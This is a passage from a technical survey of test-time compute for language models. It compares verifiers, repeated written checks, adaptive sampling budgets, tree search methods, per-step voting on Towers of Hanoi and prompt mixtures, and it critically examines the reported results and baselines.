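The new verifier beat the plain vote by 15 points on AIME. The small network that scores one sample at a time beat the vote by 13 points, so most of the gain did not require reading the whole pool. With three other models, the new verifier beat the best alternative tested by 0.7 to 4.0 points. It had no clear advantage with pools of only four samples.

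In Montgomery and colleagues' mathematics tests, by contrast, scoring samples one at a time did worse than voting. The length limits may be one reason for the difference. Montgomery and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens, whereas Kim and colleagues stopped each sample at 4,096, which is short for a reasoning model, and then prompted the model for a final answer even if it had not finished. Voting gives these forced guesses the same weight as completed solutions, but a verifier that reads hidden states may learn to recognise them. If this explanation is right, a longer limit would remove part of Kim and colleagues' 15-point gain.

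The new verifier is fast, taking 0.006 seconds to evaluate 16 finished samples. But it needs access to the model's hidden states, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

### Written checks and comparisons

A generative verifier can work through a solution in detail, but its critique may be as long as the solution. Montgomery and colleagues measured the computation this takes with Heimdall, a verifier built from the same 32-billion-weight model that wrote the solutions. Checking each of 32 solutions once took over 50% more computation than generating them. On one graphics processor, generating the solutions took 24 minutes, checking each of them twice with Heimdall took 57 minutes, and scoring them with the small discriminative verifier took under two seconds.

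At equal total computation on AIME 2025, combining the small verifier with votes beat running Heimdall once per solution at every pool size up to 128. Running Heimdall twice per solution did better once total computation exceeded the amount needed to generate about 35 solutions, because further samples then added little. Montgomery and colleagues also cite an analysis by Singhi and colleagues in which generative verification needed up to eight times as much computation as plain voting to match its accuracy.

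*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested written checks on a much larger scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each question and checked each one up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors and gave a yes-or-no verdict. A solution's score was the share of checks that approved it. If the three best solutions scored within five percentage points of one another and disagreed on the answer, the model compared each pair 100 times. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly.

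| Selector | AIME 2024, second exam (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote over 200 samples | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote over 1,000 samples | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Checks only, 200 samples | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Checks and comparisons, 200 samples | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the wrong answer, 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks, while the solutions that gave 1 as the answer passed at most 36%. A vote would almost never select such a rare answer.

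The full procedure uses about 130 million output tokens per question, which cost about $650 at the time. On every benchmark except AIME, Zhao and colleagues first ran ten checks per solution and dropped the weak candidates, which reduced the cost to about $200. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker would have reduced it to $12. With that checker, the system answered 7, 456, 119 and 84 questions correctly. It did much better than the vote on LiveBench Reasoning but slightly worse on MATH.

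The vote had a smaller budget than the checks, but a larger one would probably not have helped, since a vote over 10,000 samples on AIME was no more accurate than one over 50. The model also received no outside information about the answers, so the gain must come from the checking procedure and the computation spent on it. Each result is from a single run, and 15 AIME questions are too few to show much, but the lead of 22 questions on LiveBench Reasoning is hard to attribute to chance.

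These results seem to conflict with Mirzaei's, in which small models that picked one of eight solutions did worse than a vote. One difference is the number of judgments, since Mirzaei's models made only one choice per question. Suppose a judge approves right solutions 60% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time, and its errors are independent. If it checks each solution once, it ranks a right one above a wrong one 60% of the time, counting each tie as half. If it checks each solution 50 times, it does so about 98% of the time.

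Repetition helps only if the judge is right more often than wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this on difficult pairs selected from their own experiments, each with one right and one wrong solution. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | One comparison | Vote over five comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.2% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.1% | 61.2% |
| o1-preview | 84.5% | 92% |

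Voting over its own comparisons made GPT-4o less accurate because it tended to pick the wrong solution. The reasoning model o1-preview did much better. Mirzaei's small models were not trained for long reasoning, so they might have gained little from more checks.

Zhao and colleagues' prompts also helped. Without the instruction to rewrite the solution, the checker's error rates on AIME problems rose from 7% to 11% for right solutions and to 12% for wrong ones. A large pool is also more likely to contain a right solution that is clearly written and easy to check. On questions with at least one right solution in the pool, selection became more accurate as the pool grew, whereas best-of-N became less accurate in Montgomery and colleagues' experiment.

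A less compute-intensive way to use a model as a judge is to show it all the candidates at once. Kim and colleagues tried this with GenSelect, in which the model reads 16 solutions and picks one. With the 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model as its own judge, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks ranged from 0.1 points below that of a plain vote to 3.2 points above it. Each choice took about 130 seconds, so the extra accuracy took a lot of computing time.

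*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* suggests selectively using a judge, a model that compares an agent's candidate actions at a step. The judge usually helped when the candidates differed, but when they already agreed, it sometimes overruled a correct consensus. Calling the judge only when the vote among candidates is close can avoid this.

### Programs that pass weak tests

Votes are hard to count for code, so researchers usually choose among samples by running tests. Testing a short program takes little compute compared with generating it, but a wrong program may pass.

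Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. Each collection has an extended version with many more tests. They used the original tests to select programs and the extended ones to judge whether those programs were correct. The models included GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families, and each generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

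Accepted programs failed the stricter tests more often when they came from models with lower single-sample accuracy. For several weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the effect. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other accepted programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. The wrong programs also followed instructions about naming and layout less often than correct ones did.

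Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama, and they found no explanation for the difference.

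People wrote the tests in this experiment. A developer with a new task may have to rely on model-written tests, which can also reject correct programs.

Later experiments on mathematics suggest that the harm from extra samples depends on the verifier. Montgomery and colleagues found that best-of-N accuracy levelled off and sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, but combining the same verifier scores with vote counts prevented the fall. When Zhao and colleagues used repeated checks, accuracy was still rising at 200 samples. Neither study tested code, where counting votes would first require a way to recognise programs that do the same thing.

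### When to stop sampling

The experiments so far mostly drew the same number of samples for every question, which wastes computation on easy ones. Kim and colleagues tested a version of their verifier that scores a model's tentative answers while 64 samples are still being generated. When any answer scores above a threshold, sampling stops and that answer is returned. On MATH, this rule matched the best accuracy of the single-sample verifiers with less than half the tokens.

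A program can also ration its checks. In *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) consider answers that must pass several checks, some of which take more resources than others. Failing any one check rules an answer out, so accepting it requires evidence from every check. Their algorithm therefore concentrates on the answers that seem to need the fewest resources to confirm.

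*PETS*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a method for dividing samples among questions when a vote selects the answer. Its target is the probability that a vote over B samples gives the same answer as a vote over an unlimited number. For example, on three questions with two possible answers each, a model might give its preferred answer 90%, 60% and 52% of the time.

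| Share of the preferred answer | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 52% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 53.7% |

Going from one sample to three helps the first question most, by 7.2 points. The next two samples should go to the second question, where they add 3.5 points, compared with 1.9 on the first. On the third question, the two answers are so close to equally likely that a few extra samples hardly matter. The method adds samples in pairs because, with two possible answers, a second sample can only confirm the first or produce a tie.

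In practice, these percentages are unknown. For questions that arrive one at a time, one version of the program draws four samples per question and compares the answers. Four matching answers suggest an easy question, and four different answers suggest a hard one. The program sets a budget for each pattern using a set of training questions. For a complete batch of questions, another version draws one sample at a time, updates its estimates and chooses the question where the estimated improvement from another sample is largest.

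Liu, Qu and colleagues measured how many samples each method needed to match the answers of a 64-sample vote on every question. On GPQA with Qwen3-4B, the batch version needed 2,780 samples (about 14 per question), while an equal split needed 11,013 (about 56 per question). The one-at-a-time version needed 4,662, compared with 9,520 for an equal split of the questions left after training. This version was less reliable on small contest sets, and it needed more samples than an equal split in five of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark.

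The fourfold saving depends on requiring complete agreement with the 64-sample vote. Splitting the batch version's budget equally, at 14 samples per question, gave the same answer as that vote on 96% of the GPQA questions. Accuracy was 68.9% with the equal split and 69.7% with the batch version. Across all five models, the batch version's advantage in GPQA accuracy at equal budgets ranged from −0.2 to 1.0 points.

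An answer that matches a large vote can also be wrong. The method cannot detect when the model's most common answer is wrong, because four samples that agree look the same whether their answer is right or wrong.

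## Tree search and planning over partial solutions

The selectors in the previous section mostly choose among finished answers, while partial-solution search scores the work after every step. One wrong score can discard the only partial solution that would have led to a correct answer. Search has produced large gains on a puzzle with short steps that are easy to judge. On most other tasks the gains have been small, and search has often used many times as much compute as sampling.

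### Tree of Thoughts on one puzzle

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had GPT-4 build solutions in a loop of four operations:

1. Propose: the program shows the model a partial solution and asks for several possible next steps.
2. Score: the model rates how likely each resulting state is to lead to a solution.
3. Keep: the program keeps the best few states and drops the rest.
4. Expand: the program returns to the first operation with each state it kept.

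In Game of 24, each step combines two of the remaining numbers, so a solution takes three steps. Take the puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13. The model might propose these openings, among others:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

The model rates each state three times, as sure, maybe or impossible, and the program keeps the five states with the best ratings. If the starting numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. The model can then propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24. The full solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A single chain of thought that starts with 4 + 9 can no longer reach 24. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first step.

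The search makes one proposal call in the first round and five in each of the next two, for a total of 11. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports about 70 states visited per puzzle, and rating each state three times adds about 210 calls. One puzzle therefore takes roughly 220 calls, compared with one for a single chain of thought.

### The 74% result and its baselines

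Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles. It solved 4% of them with a single chain of thought and 74% with the tree search. When they drew 100 independent chains per puzzle, at least one chain was correct for 49% of the puzzles.

The 49% is coverage, so it assumes a perfect selector. That assumption is fair in Game of 24 because answers are easy to check. The search therefore leads repeated sampling by 25 points, not 70. The search also cost more, at $0.74 per puzzle compared with $0.47 for the 100 chains.

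Wang and colleagues repeated the test on the same puzzles in their equal-cost comparison. The final answer from the 100 chains is the most common one.

| Method and model | Returned answer is right | At least one answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% |
| 100 chains, GPT-4 | 17% | 56% |
| Tree search, GPT-3.5 | 25% | 35% |
| 100 chains, GPT-3.5 | 4% | 46% |

Wang and colleagues write that tree search lost to voting by a wide margin with GPT-3.5, but their results show this only when a checker was used. Tree search beat voting with GPT-3.5 when there was no checker, and with GPT-4 whether or not there was one.

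The GPT-4 result is the best evidence in this literature that search can reach solutions that independent samples seldom find. About 7.6% of GPT-4's chains were correct. If every puzzle had that success rate, 100 chains would have solved nearly all of them. The 44% of puzzles that 100 chains left unsolved must therefore have had much lower rates, and the search solved many of them.

The search's lead might still shrink at equal cost. Wang and colleagues spent $1.60 per puzzle on the search, enough for about 340 chains at the price Yao and colleagues paid. To match the search, the extra chains would have to cut the failure rate from 44% to 24%, which would require a power-law exponent of about 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents between 0.19 and 0.37 for Pythia on competition mathematics. Those come from a different model and task, but they suggest that more chains would close only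 part of the gap.

### Proposals and scores

A plausible explanation for the difference between the two models is that GPT-3.5 scores partial solutions poorly. Wang and colleagues tested this by using one model to propose steps and another to score them.

| Proposes steps | Scores steps | Returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 30% |
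| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 25% |
| GPT-4 | Random choice | 0% |

The search fails completely without a meaningful score, but GPT-3.5's scores were nearly as useful as GPT-4's. Using GPT-3.5 for scoring also cut the cost of 100 puzzles from $160 to $34. Replacing the model that proposed steps made a difference of more than 40 points. Yao and colleagues tried a similar swap and also concluded that proposing good steps was harder than scoring them.

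A weak scorer may do less harm in Game of 24 than in most other tasks. By the last step only two numbers remain, and judging them takes one line of arithmetic. The program also keeps five states, so a good opening stays in the search even if four others score higher. Keeping only one state lowered accuracy from 74% to 65%.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree of Thoughts, as used here, moves forward one level at a time and never returns to a state it dropped. Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs used long before language models, keeps the whole tree and can go back to a neglected branch. It repeats four steps:

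1. Selection: starting from the root, the program moves to the child with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), until it reaches a state it has not fully expanded. Q is the child's average result so far, n is how often the program has visited it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets how much the program favors neglected branches.
2. Expansion: the model proposes one or more next steps from that state.
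3. Evaluation: the model completes the solution from there, or a scorer rates the unfinished state.
4. Update: the program adds the result to the average of every state on the path back to the root.

Suppose the program has visited branch A seven times with an average result of 0.6, and branch B three times with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, A's value is 0.6 + √(ln 10 / 7) = 1.17 and B's is 0.5 + √(ln 10 / 3) = 1.38. The program tries B, although its average is lower. If that attempt fails, B's average drops to 0.375 and its value to 1.15, while A's value rises slightly to 1.19, so the program tries A next.

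RAP, from *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023), applies tree search to reasoning and planning problems. It uses one prompt to get possible actions from the model and another to have the model predict the state each action would produce, such as the new arrangement of a set of blocks. The reward for a step can combine the probability the model assigned to the action with the model's judgment of whether the step helps. The actions, states and rewards all come from the model, so a wrong prediction about the state can cause errors in every later step on that branch.

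*Language Agent Tree Search* (LATS; Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the predicted states with real ones where it can. The agent takes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and the tree stores the result. The model scores each state, and after a failed attempt it writes a reflection that later attempts can read. The results of actions come from outside the model, so a fair baseline needs access to them too. The search must also be able to return to an earlier state, which is easy when testing a program but impossible after the agent has sent an email.

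### How accurate the scorer has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how much a search depends on its scorer. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries for two test sets, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K problems. Chen and colleagues compared best-of-5, up to ten rounds of revision, and a form of Monte Carlo tree search that built each program one clause or line at a time. In the search, the model completed each partial program, which then received the score of its best completion.

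They first simulated scorers of known reliability by computing a score from the correct answer, then inverting it with a fixed probability. Tree search did worse than the other two methods when the scorer was reliable 80% of the time or less. At 90%, its accuracy jumped and it began to overtake them.

A search may need a better scorer than best-of-N does, because it relies on the scorer for several choices rather than one. If a search follows one path through five choices and makes each correctly 80% of the time, it stays on a good path only 33% of the time. At 90% per choice this rises to 59%, and at 98% to 90%.

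Most real scorers were below the threshold. Given one right and one wrong program, GPT-3.5 picked the right one 67% of the time on Spider and 64% on Bird, where guessing would give 50%. Running the programs and showing the model the output raised these figures to 90% and 89%. Anyone who has the database can get this output without knowing the correct answer. GPT-4 reached 94% on GSM8K without such help, but Chen and colleagues found it too expensive to use in the full search.

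The table shows the share of questions answered correctly when the scorers could see the output of each program.

| Scorer | Spider, best-of-5 | Spider, tree search | Bird, best-of-5 | Bird, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 65.5% | 62.5% | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 66.0% | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained as a scorer | 70.3% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Perfect scorer | 71.0% | 76.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

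Tree search beat best-of-5 by a statistically significant margin only on Spider with a perfect scorer. With the three real scorers, it took about 265 seconds per question on Bird, compared with about 17 for best-of-5. Best-of-N could have drawn far more than five programs in that time, so even the five-point lead with a perfect scorer does not show that tree search used its computation better.

A perfect scorer also gives no guidance until the model completes a correct program, because every partial program scores zero until then. On Bird, revision with a perfect scorer solved 25 questions that tree search missed. In 12 of those, tree search had chosen the wrong branch from several with the same score.

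The implementation may have put tree search at a disadvantage. It always extended the highest-scoring partial program, with no bonus for less-explored branches, and returned the first complete program that reached the top of its list. Chen and colleagues observed that once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search hardly explored anything else. Standard Monte Carlo tree search would eventually explore other branches, but it would need even more completions.

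### Checks and search outside the model

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's judgment of its own answers with exact checks by ordinary programs. They used 100 problems from each of four tasks: Game of 24; graph coloring, in which linked points must have different colors; Blocksworld, a block-stacking task; and a version of Blocksworld with its terms disguised. In the second and third columns of figures, GPT-4 could revise its answer for up to 15 rounds. In the last two columns, the program repeated the original prompt and gave no feedback.

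| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks its own answers | Exact checker reports the first error | Exact checker, 15 fresh attempts | Exact checker, 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-checking lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colorings and 97% of correct plans in disguised Blocksworld, so it usually replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

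The Game of 24 result is more puzzling. On a separate set of 4,100 proposed solutions, GPT-4 accepted 10% of the wrong ones and rejected 21% of the right ones. By the formula for an imperfect verifier, redrawing until such a judge accepts should return a right answer about 29% of the time, even if only 5% of attempts are right. The actual loop returned one 3% of the time, probably because GPT-4 was much worse at spotting errors in its own attempts than in the 4,100 test solutions.

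Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. This fits the results for graph coloring and disguised Blocksworld, where 15 fresh attempts did slightly better than 15 rounds with feedback. But in ordinary Blocksworld, 15 rounds solved 60% of the problems when the checker only reported that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it named the first mistaken action. Fresh attempts use fewer prompt tokens, because their prompts do not grow with each earlier try.

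With an exact checker, the search can also run without the model. In *Thought of Search* (2024), Katz, Kokel and colleagues asked a language model to write two pieces of code for each kind of problem, one that lists the legal next steps from any state and one that recognizes a solution. A person pointed out mistakes until the code was right. A standard search algorithm then used the code without calling the model again.

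An ordinary computer can search every possible sequence of steps in Game of 24 in a fraction of a second. Two numbers can be combined in at most six ways: a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. Four numbers form six pairs, three numbers form three, and two form one, so there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences.

Katz and colleagues solved every problem in their four test sets with a few model calls per set, and they estimate that earlier methods need up to hundreds of thousands of calls. That estimate is consistent with the count for Tree of Thoughts. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) reports that the puzzle collection behind the Tree of Thoughts test has 1,362 games, and 220 calls for each would come to about 300,000. The approach Katz and colleagues used works only if the rules of the task can be written as code and the number of states is small enough to search. For open-ended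 mathematics or research questions, nobody can list the legal next steps.

### Budgets that a search cannot use

Independent sampling can use any budget because it can always draw another sample. A tree search may need a minimum amount of computation before it returns anything, or it may run out of branches to explore. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found one method with each problem.

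The first, DPTS, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Its averages are unreliable until the model has completed several solutions, so it explores almost at random at first. The second, SSDP, saves tokens by merging similar branches. It represents each step's meaning as a list of numbers. When two steps are more than 75% similar by this measure, it permanently discards one of them and any steps that could have followed it.

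Mahila and colleagues gave both methods between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens per problem. The table shows how often each produced any final answer, right or wrong, on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPTS | 26.0% | 46.6% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| SSDP | 67.4% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |

With the smallest budget, DPTS gave no answer on 74% of the problems. It improved steadily with more tokens. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 23.4% to 45.5% over the same range of budgets.

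SSDP used an average of about 2,000 tokens regardless of the token limit. On GSM8K with the smaller model, 1,308 of its 1,319 searches ended because no branches were left, and accuracy stayed at about 24%. Mahila and colleagues suggest that smaller models give different steps more similar representations, so the fixed threshold merges steps that should stay separate. On MATH-500, SSDP did finish more problems as the limit rose. A higher limit can help with a few long problems without changing average token use much.

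The study did not include independent sampling, so it is hard to say whether either search was worth running. SSDP with Llama-3.1-8B solved 56.6% of GSM8K problems. In the large sampling experiment by Brown and colleagues, a single sample from the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 77% of the GSM8K problems they used. The prompts and problem sets differed, but a search that scores 20 points below a single sample from a similar model has probably reduced accuracy overall.

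Even when branches remain, they may be near copies of each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) generated eight branches for each of 100 creative-writing prompts. Ordinary Tree of Thoughts branching gave an average of only 2.0 distinct responses at a temperature of 0.5 and 2.8 at 1.0. When each branch instead started with text that reflected a different choice, such as the intended audience, the averages rose to 4.2 and 4.9, as did the quality ratings. Variety is a goal in itself in creative writing, so these results do not show that more varied branches would solve more mathematics problems.

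Madahar (2025), in *Lateral Tree-of-Thoughts Surpasses ToT by Incorporating Logically-Consistent, Low-Utility Candidates*, describes a second way to waste a large compute budget. Early scores are higher for steps that help immediately, so the program drops sound ideas that need several more steps to prove useful. Keeping more branches takes much more computation. A program that keeps four new branches from every state has four after one step, 256 after four and about 65,000 after eight.

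Madahar's method gives each state one score for promise and another for logical consistency. Branches that seem consistent but unpromising go through rounds of elimination. The program extends each branch a little, drops the weakest, and gives the survivors longer extensions. If each round halves the number of branches and doubles the length of the extensions, every round uses the same amount of computation. Starting with 64 branches, six rounds use as much computation as 384 short extensions. Madahar reports that the method matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary tree search with equal computation on mathematics, code and Game of 24.

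### Search on top of reasoning models

The models in most of these experiments wrote short solutions and rarely revisited a step. Reasoning models already try an approach, detect a problem and start again within one long answer, so an external search may repeat that work. External search is also harder to run with these models, because their long, unstructured reasoning has no clear boundaries between steps, and many commercial services do not let a program continue from a partial chain of thought.

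*ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested beam search, which, like Tree of Thoughts, keeps the best few partial solutions after each step. The models tested included gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model. A separate model trained to rate reasoning steps scored the candidates for both beam search and best-of-N. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

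| Method | GPQA-Diamond | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 70.3% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Best-of-N | 72.2% | 85.4% | 78.8% |
| Beam search | 73.2% | 87.8% | 78.4% |

Beam search leads best-of-N by about two questions out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond and four tasks out of 164 on HumanEval+, but trails by one or two tasks on MBPP+. Chance could easily explain differences of this size. Smirnov and colleagues found that, across all the models they tested, beam search took substantially more computation and often did worse than best-of-N or even a plain vote.

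The exception was mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is not a reasoning model. There, beam search with the trained step scorer had the highest accuracy of any method. That scorer was trained mainly on mathematics, and on code it was no more reliable than simple measures of the model's own uncertainty. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the scorer limits how well search works. For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, the best method on HumanEval+ spent extra computation only on steps where the model was uncertain.

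### Voting on a million single steps

Long tasks pose a different problem because, although each step may be easy, there are so many that a mistake somewhere is almost certain. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an unrecoverable error at each step, it completes 100 steps without error about 90% of the time, 1,000 steps about 37% of the time and 10,000 steps less than once in 20,000 tries.

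*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, presents MAKER, a system that votes on every step. The test task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Without voting, a model would need an error rate of at most one in about 1.5 million steps to have an even chance of finishing.

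MAKER makes a new set of model calls for each move. Each call receives the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, and it returns a move and the resulting position. The program keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It discards samples that are unusually long or in the wrong format, because these are signs of faulty reasoning.

Suppose a sample is right with probability p and all errors give the same wrong answer, which is the hardest case for the vote. The lead of the right answer then goes up by one with probability p and down by one otherwise. This is the gambler's ruin problem, and the chance that the right answer wins is

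1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At p = 0.99, the odds of an error fall by a factor of 99 each time the required lead increases by one vote. The table gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Required lead, k | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

With such accurate samples, a vote with a required lead of k ends after slightly more than k samples on average, so near-certain success takes three or four times as many samples as a single pass. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues completed the full task without an error, using GPT-4.1-mini and a required lead of three.

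The calculation depends on being able to divide the task into steps in advance and to fit everything each call needs into a short prompt. Equivalent answers must also be written identically so that a program can count them. Most importantly, the model must produce the right answer more often than any other at every step, because otherwise the vote selects a wrong move.

The Towers of Hanoi meets all these conditions, partly because the prompt contains the rule for finding the next move, which a few lines of code could also apply. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out a known procedure reliably for a very long time, but it does not test whether the model can find one. In Game of 24, a vote on the first step would return the opening that GPT-4 proposes most often, and most of GPT-4's chains had failed by the end of that step.

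## Varying the prompt and searching for a better one

When the model's most common answer is wrong, adding more samples to the vote does not help, but a different prompt may, because it changes how likely the model is to give each answer. Developers can sample answers to one problem with several prompts and pool the answers, or they can search once for a better prompt, usually with labelled examples, and reuse it on every later question.

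### Why a mixture of prompts could help a vote

Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time with either of two prompts. With the first prompt, it gives a particular wrong answer, X, 40% of the time. With the second, it gives a different wrong answer, Y, 40% of the time. The remaining answers are scattered. A vote over many samples from either prompt alone returns the wrong answer. If half the samples use each prompt, the right answer still gets 30% of the votes, but X and Y get only 20% each, so the vote returns the right answer.

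Mixing prompts helps only if they lead to different errors. If both lead to the same wrong answer, X, mixing them doesn't help. Mixing in a weak prompt can also do harm. Suppose the first prompt gives the right answer 50% of the time and X 30% of the time, while the second gives the right answer 10% of the time and X 60% of the time. An equal mixture gives the right answer 30% of the time and X 45% of the time, so a vote returns X, even though a vote using only the first prompt would have returned the right answer.

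### Prompt mixtures in a mathematics competition

In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tested prompt mixtures in AIMO 3, a competition in which a program has five hours on one graphics processor to solve 50 olympiad-level problems. The model, gpt-oss-120b, made eight attempts at each problem at a temperature of 1.0 and could run Python code. The program stopped early if four attempts agreed, and gave confident attempts more weight in the vote.

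The original prompt told the model to explore, plan and verify. Three alternatives told it to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and recall a standard technique. Two later prompts told it to start with code or with equations.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Runs | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original for all | 21 | 39.3 on average |
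| Five original, one of each alternative | 1 | 40 |
| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 1 | 40 |
| Two of each | 1 | 38 |
| Small cases for all | 1 | 37 |
| Backwards for all | 1 | 39 |
| Classify for all | 1 | 36 |
| Code first for all | 3 | 41, 38, 34 |
| Equations first for all | 1 | 39 |

The data do not establish Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity means worse performance. The 21 baseline runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, so a single run at 38 or 40 is well within normal variation. The three mixtures average 39.3, the same as the baseline. With so few runs, a true gain or loss of about two problems could easily go unnoticed. There is slightly better evidence that the alternatives are weaker when used alone, since their seven runs average 37.7.

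A single good run can be misleading. The code-first prompt scored 41 on its first run, which looked like an improvement, but two repeats brought its average below the baseline. Nitarach tried 13 variations of the gpt-oss-120b system, including changes of temperature. Even if none of them had any effect, the best of 13 single runs would score about 42 on average.

Another explanation for the lack of a gain is that sampling at a temperature of 1.0 already produces enough variety. To test this, Nitarach lowered the temperature to 0.5, where different prompts should help more. The equal mixture scored 36 and the original prompt 38. Each score comes from one run, so this test is also inconclusive.

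### A correlation estimate that cannot detect correlation

Nitarach also argues that different prompts have no correlated errors left to remove, because all 19 of the study's correlation estimates are negative. In fact, the estimator gives a negative number whatever the data. If v of N attempts at a problem are right and p̂ = v/N, the estimate is

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)].

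The first term in the numerator is the share of pairs of attempts in which both are right. Taking out a factor of p̂ = v/N, the numerator becomes

p̂ [(v − 1)/(N − 1) − v/N] = p̂ (v − N) / [N(N − 1)] = −p̂(1 − p̂) / (N − 1).

Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves

ρ̂ = −1/(N − 1).

The number of right answers cancels out, so with eight attempts the estimate is −0.143 whether one attempt is right or seven are. The formula matches the published values, which are −0.5 for three attempts, −0.25 for five, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen. This happens because the formula calculates p̂ from the same attempts whose pairs it counts. After one right attempt is set aside, a smaller share of the remaining attempts is right, as when drawing cards without replacement.

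The estimates therefore do not show whether errors are correlated, and they cannot be used to calculate effective sample size. Even a correct estimate of zero would not rule out a benefit from different prompts. In the example with X and Y, the samples from each prompt are independent, but mixing the prompts still changes the winner.

### Coverage, stronger models and fewer samples

The competition's hosts measured gpt-oss-120b's coverage on the private problem set at about 45.5 out of 50 with 20 samples (95% interval 43 to 48) and about 49 with 100. The 20-sample figure is 6.2 problems above the average voting score and 3.5 above Nitarach's best run of 42. The paper attributes the whole gap to poor selection, but each vote used at most eight samples, so some of the missing answers may not have been among them. A better selector might still recover several problems, which is more than any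 prompt change in the study did.

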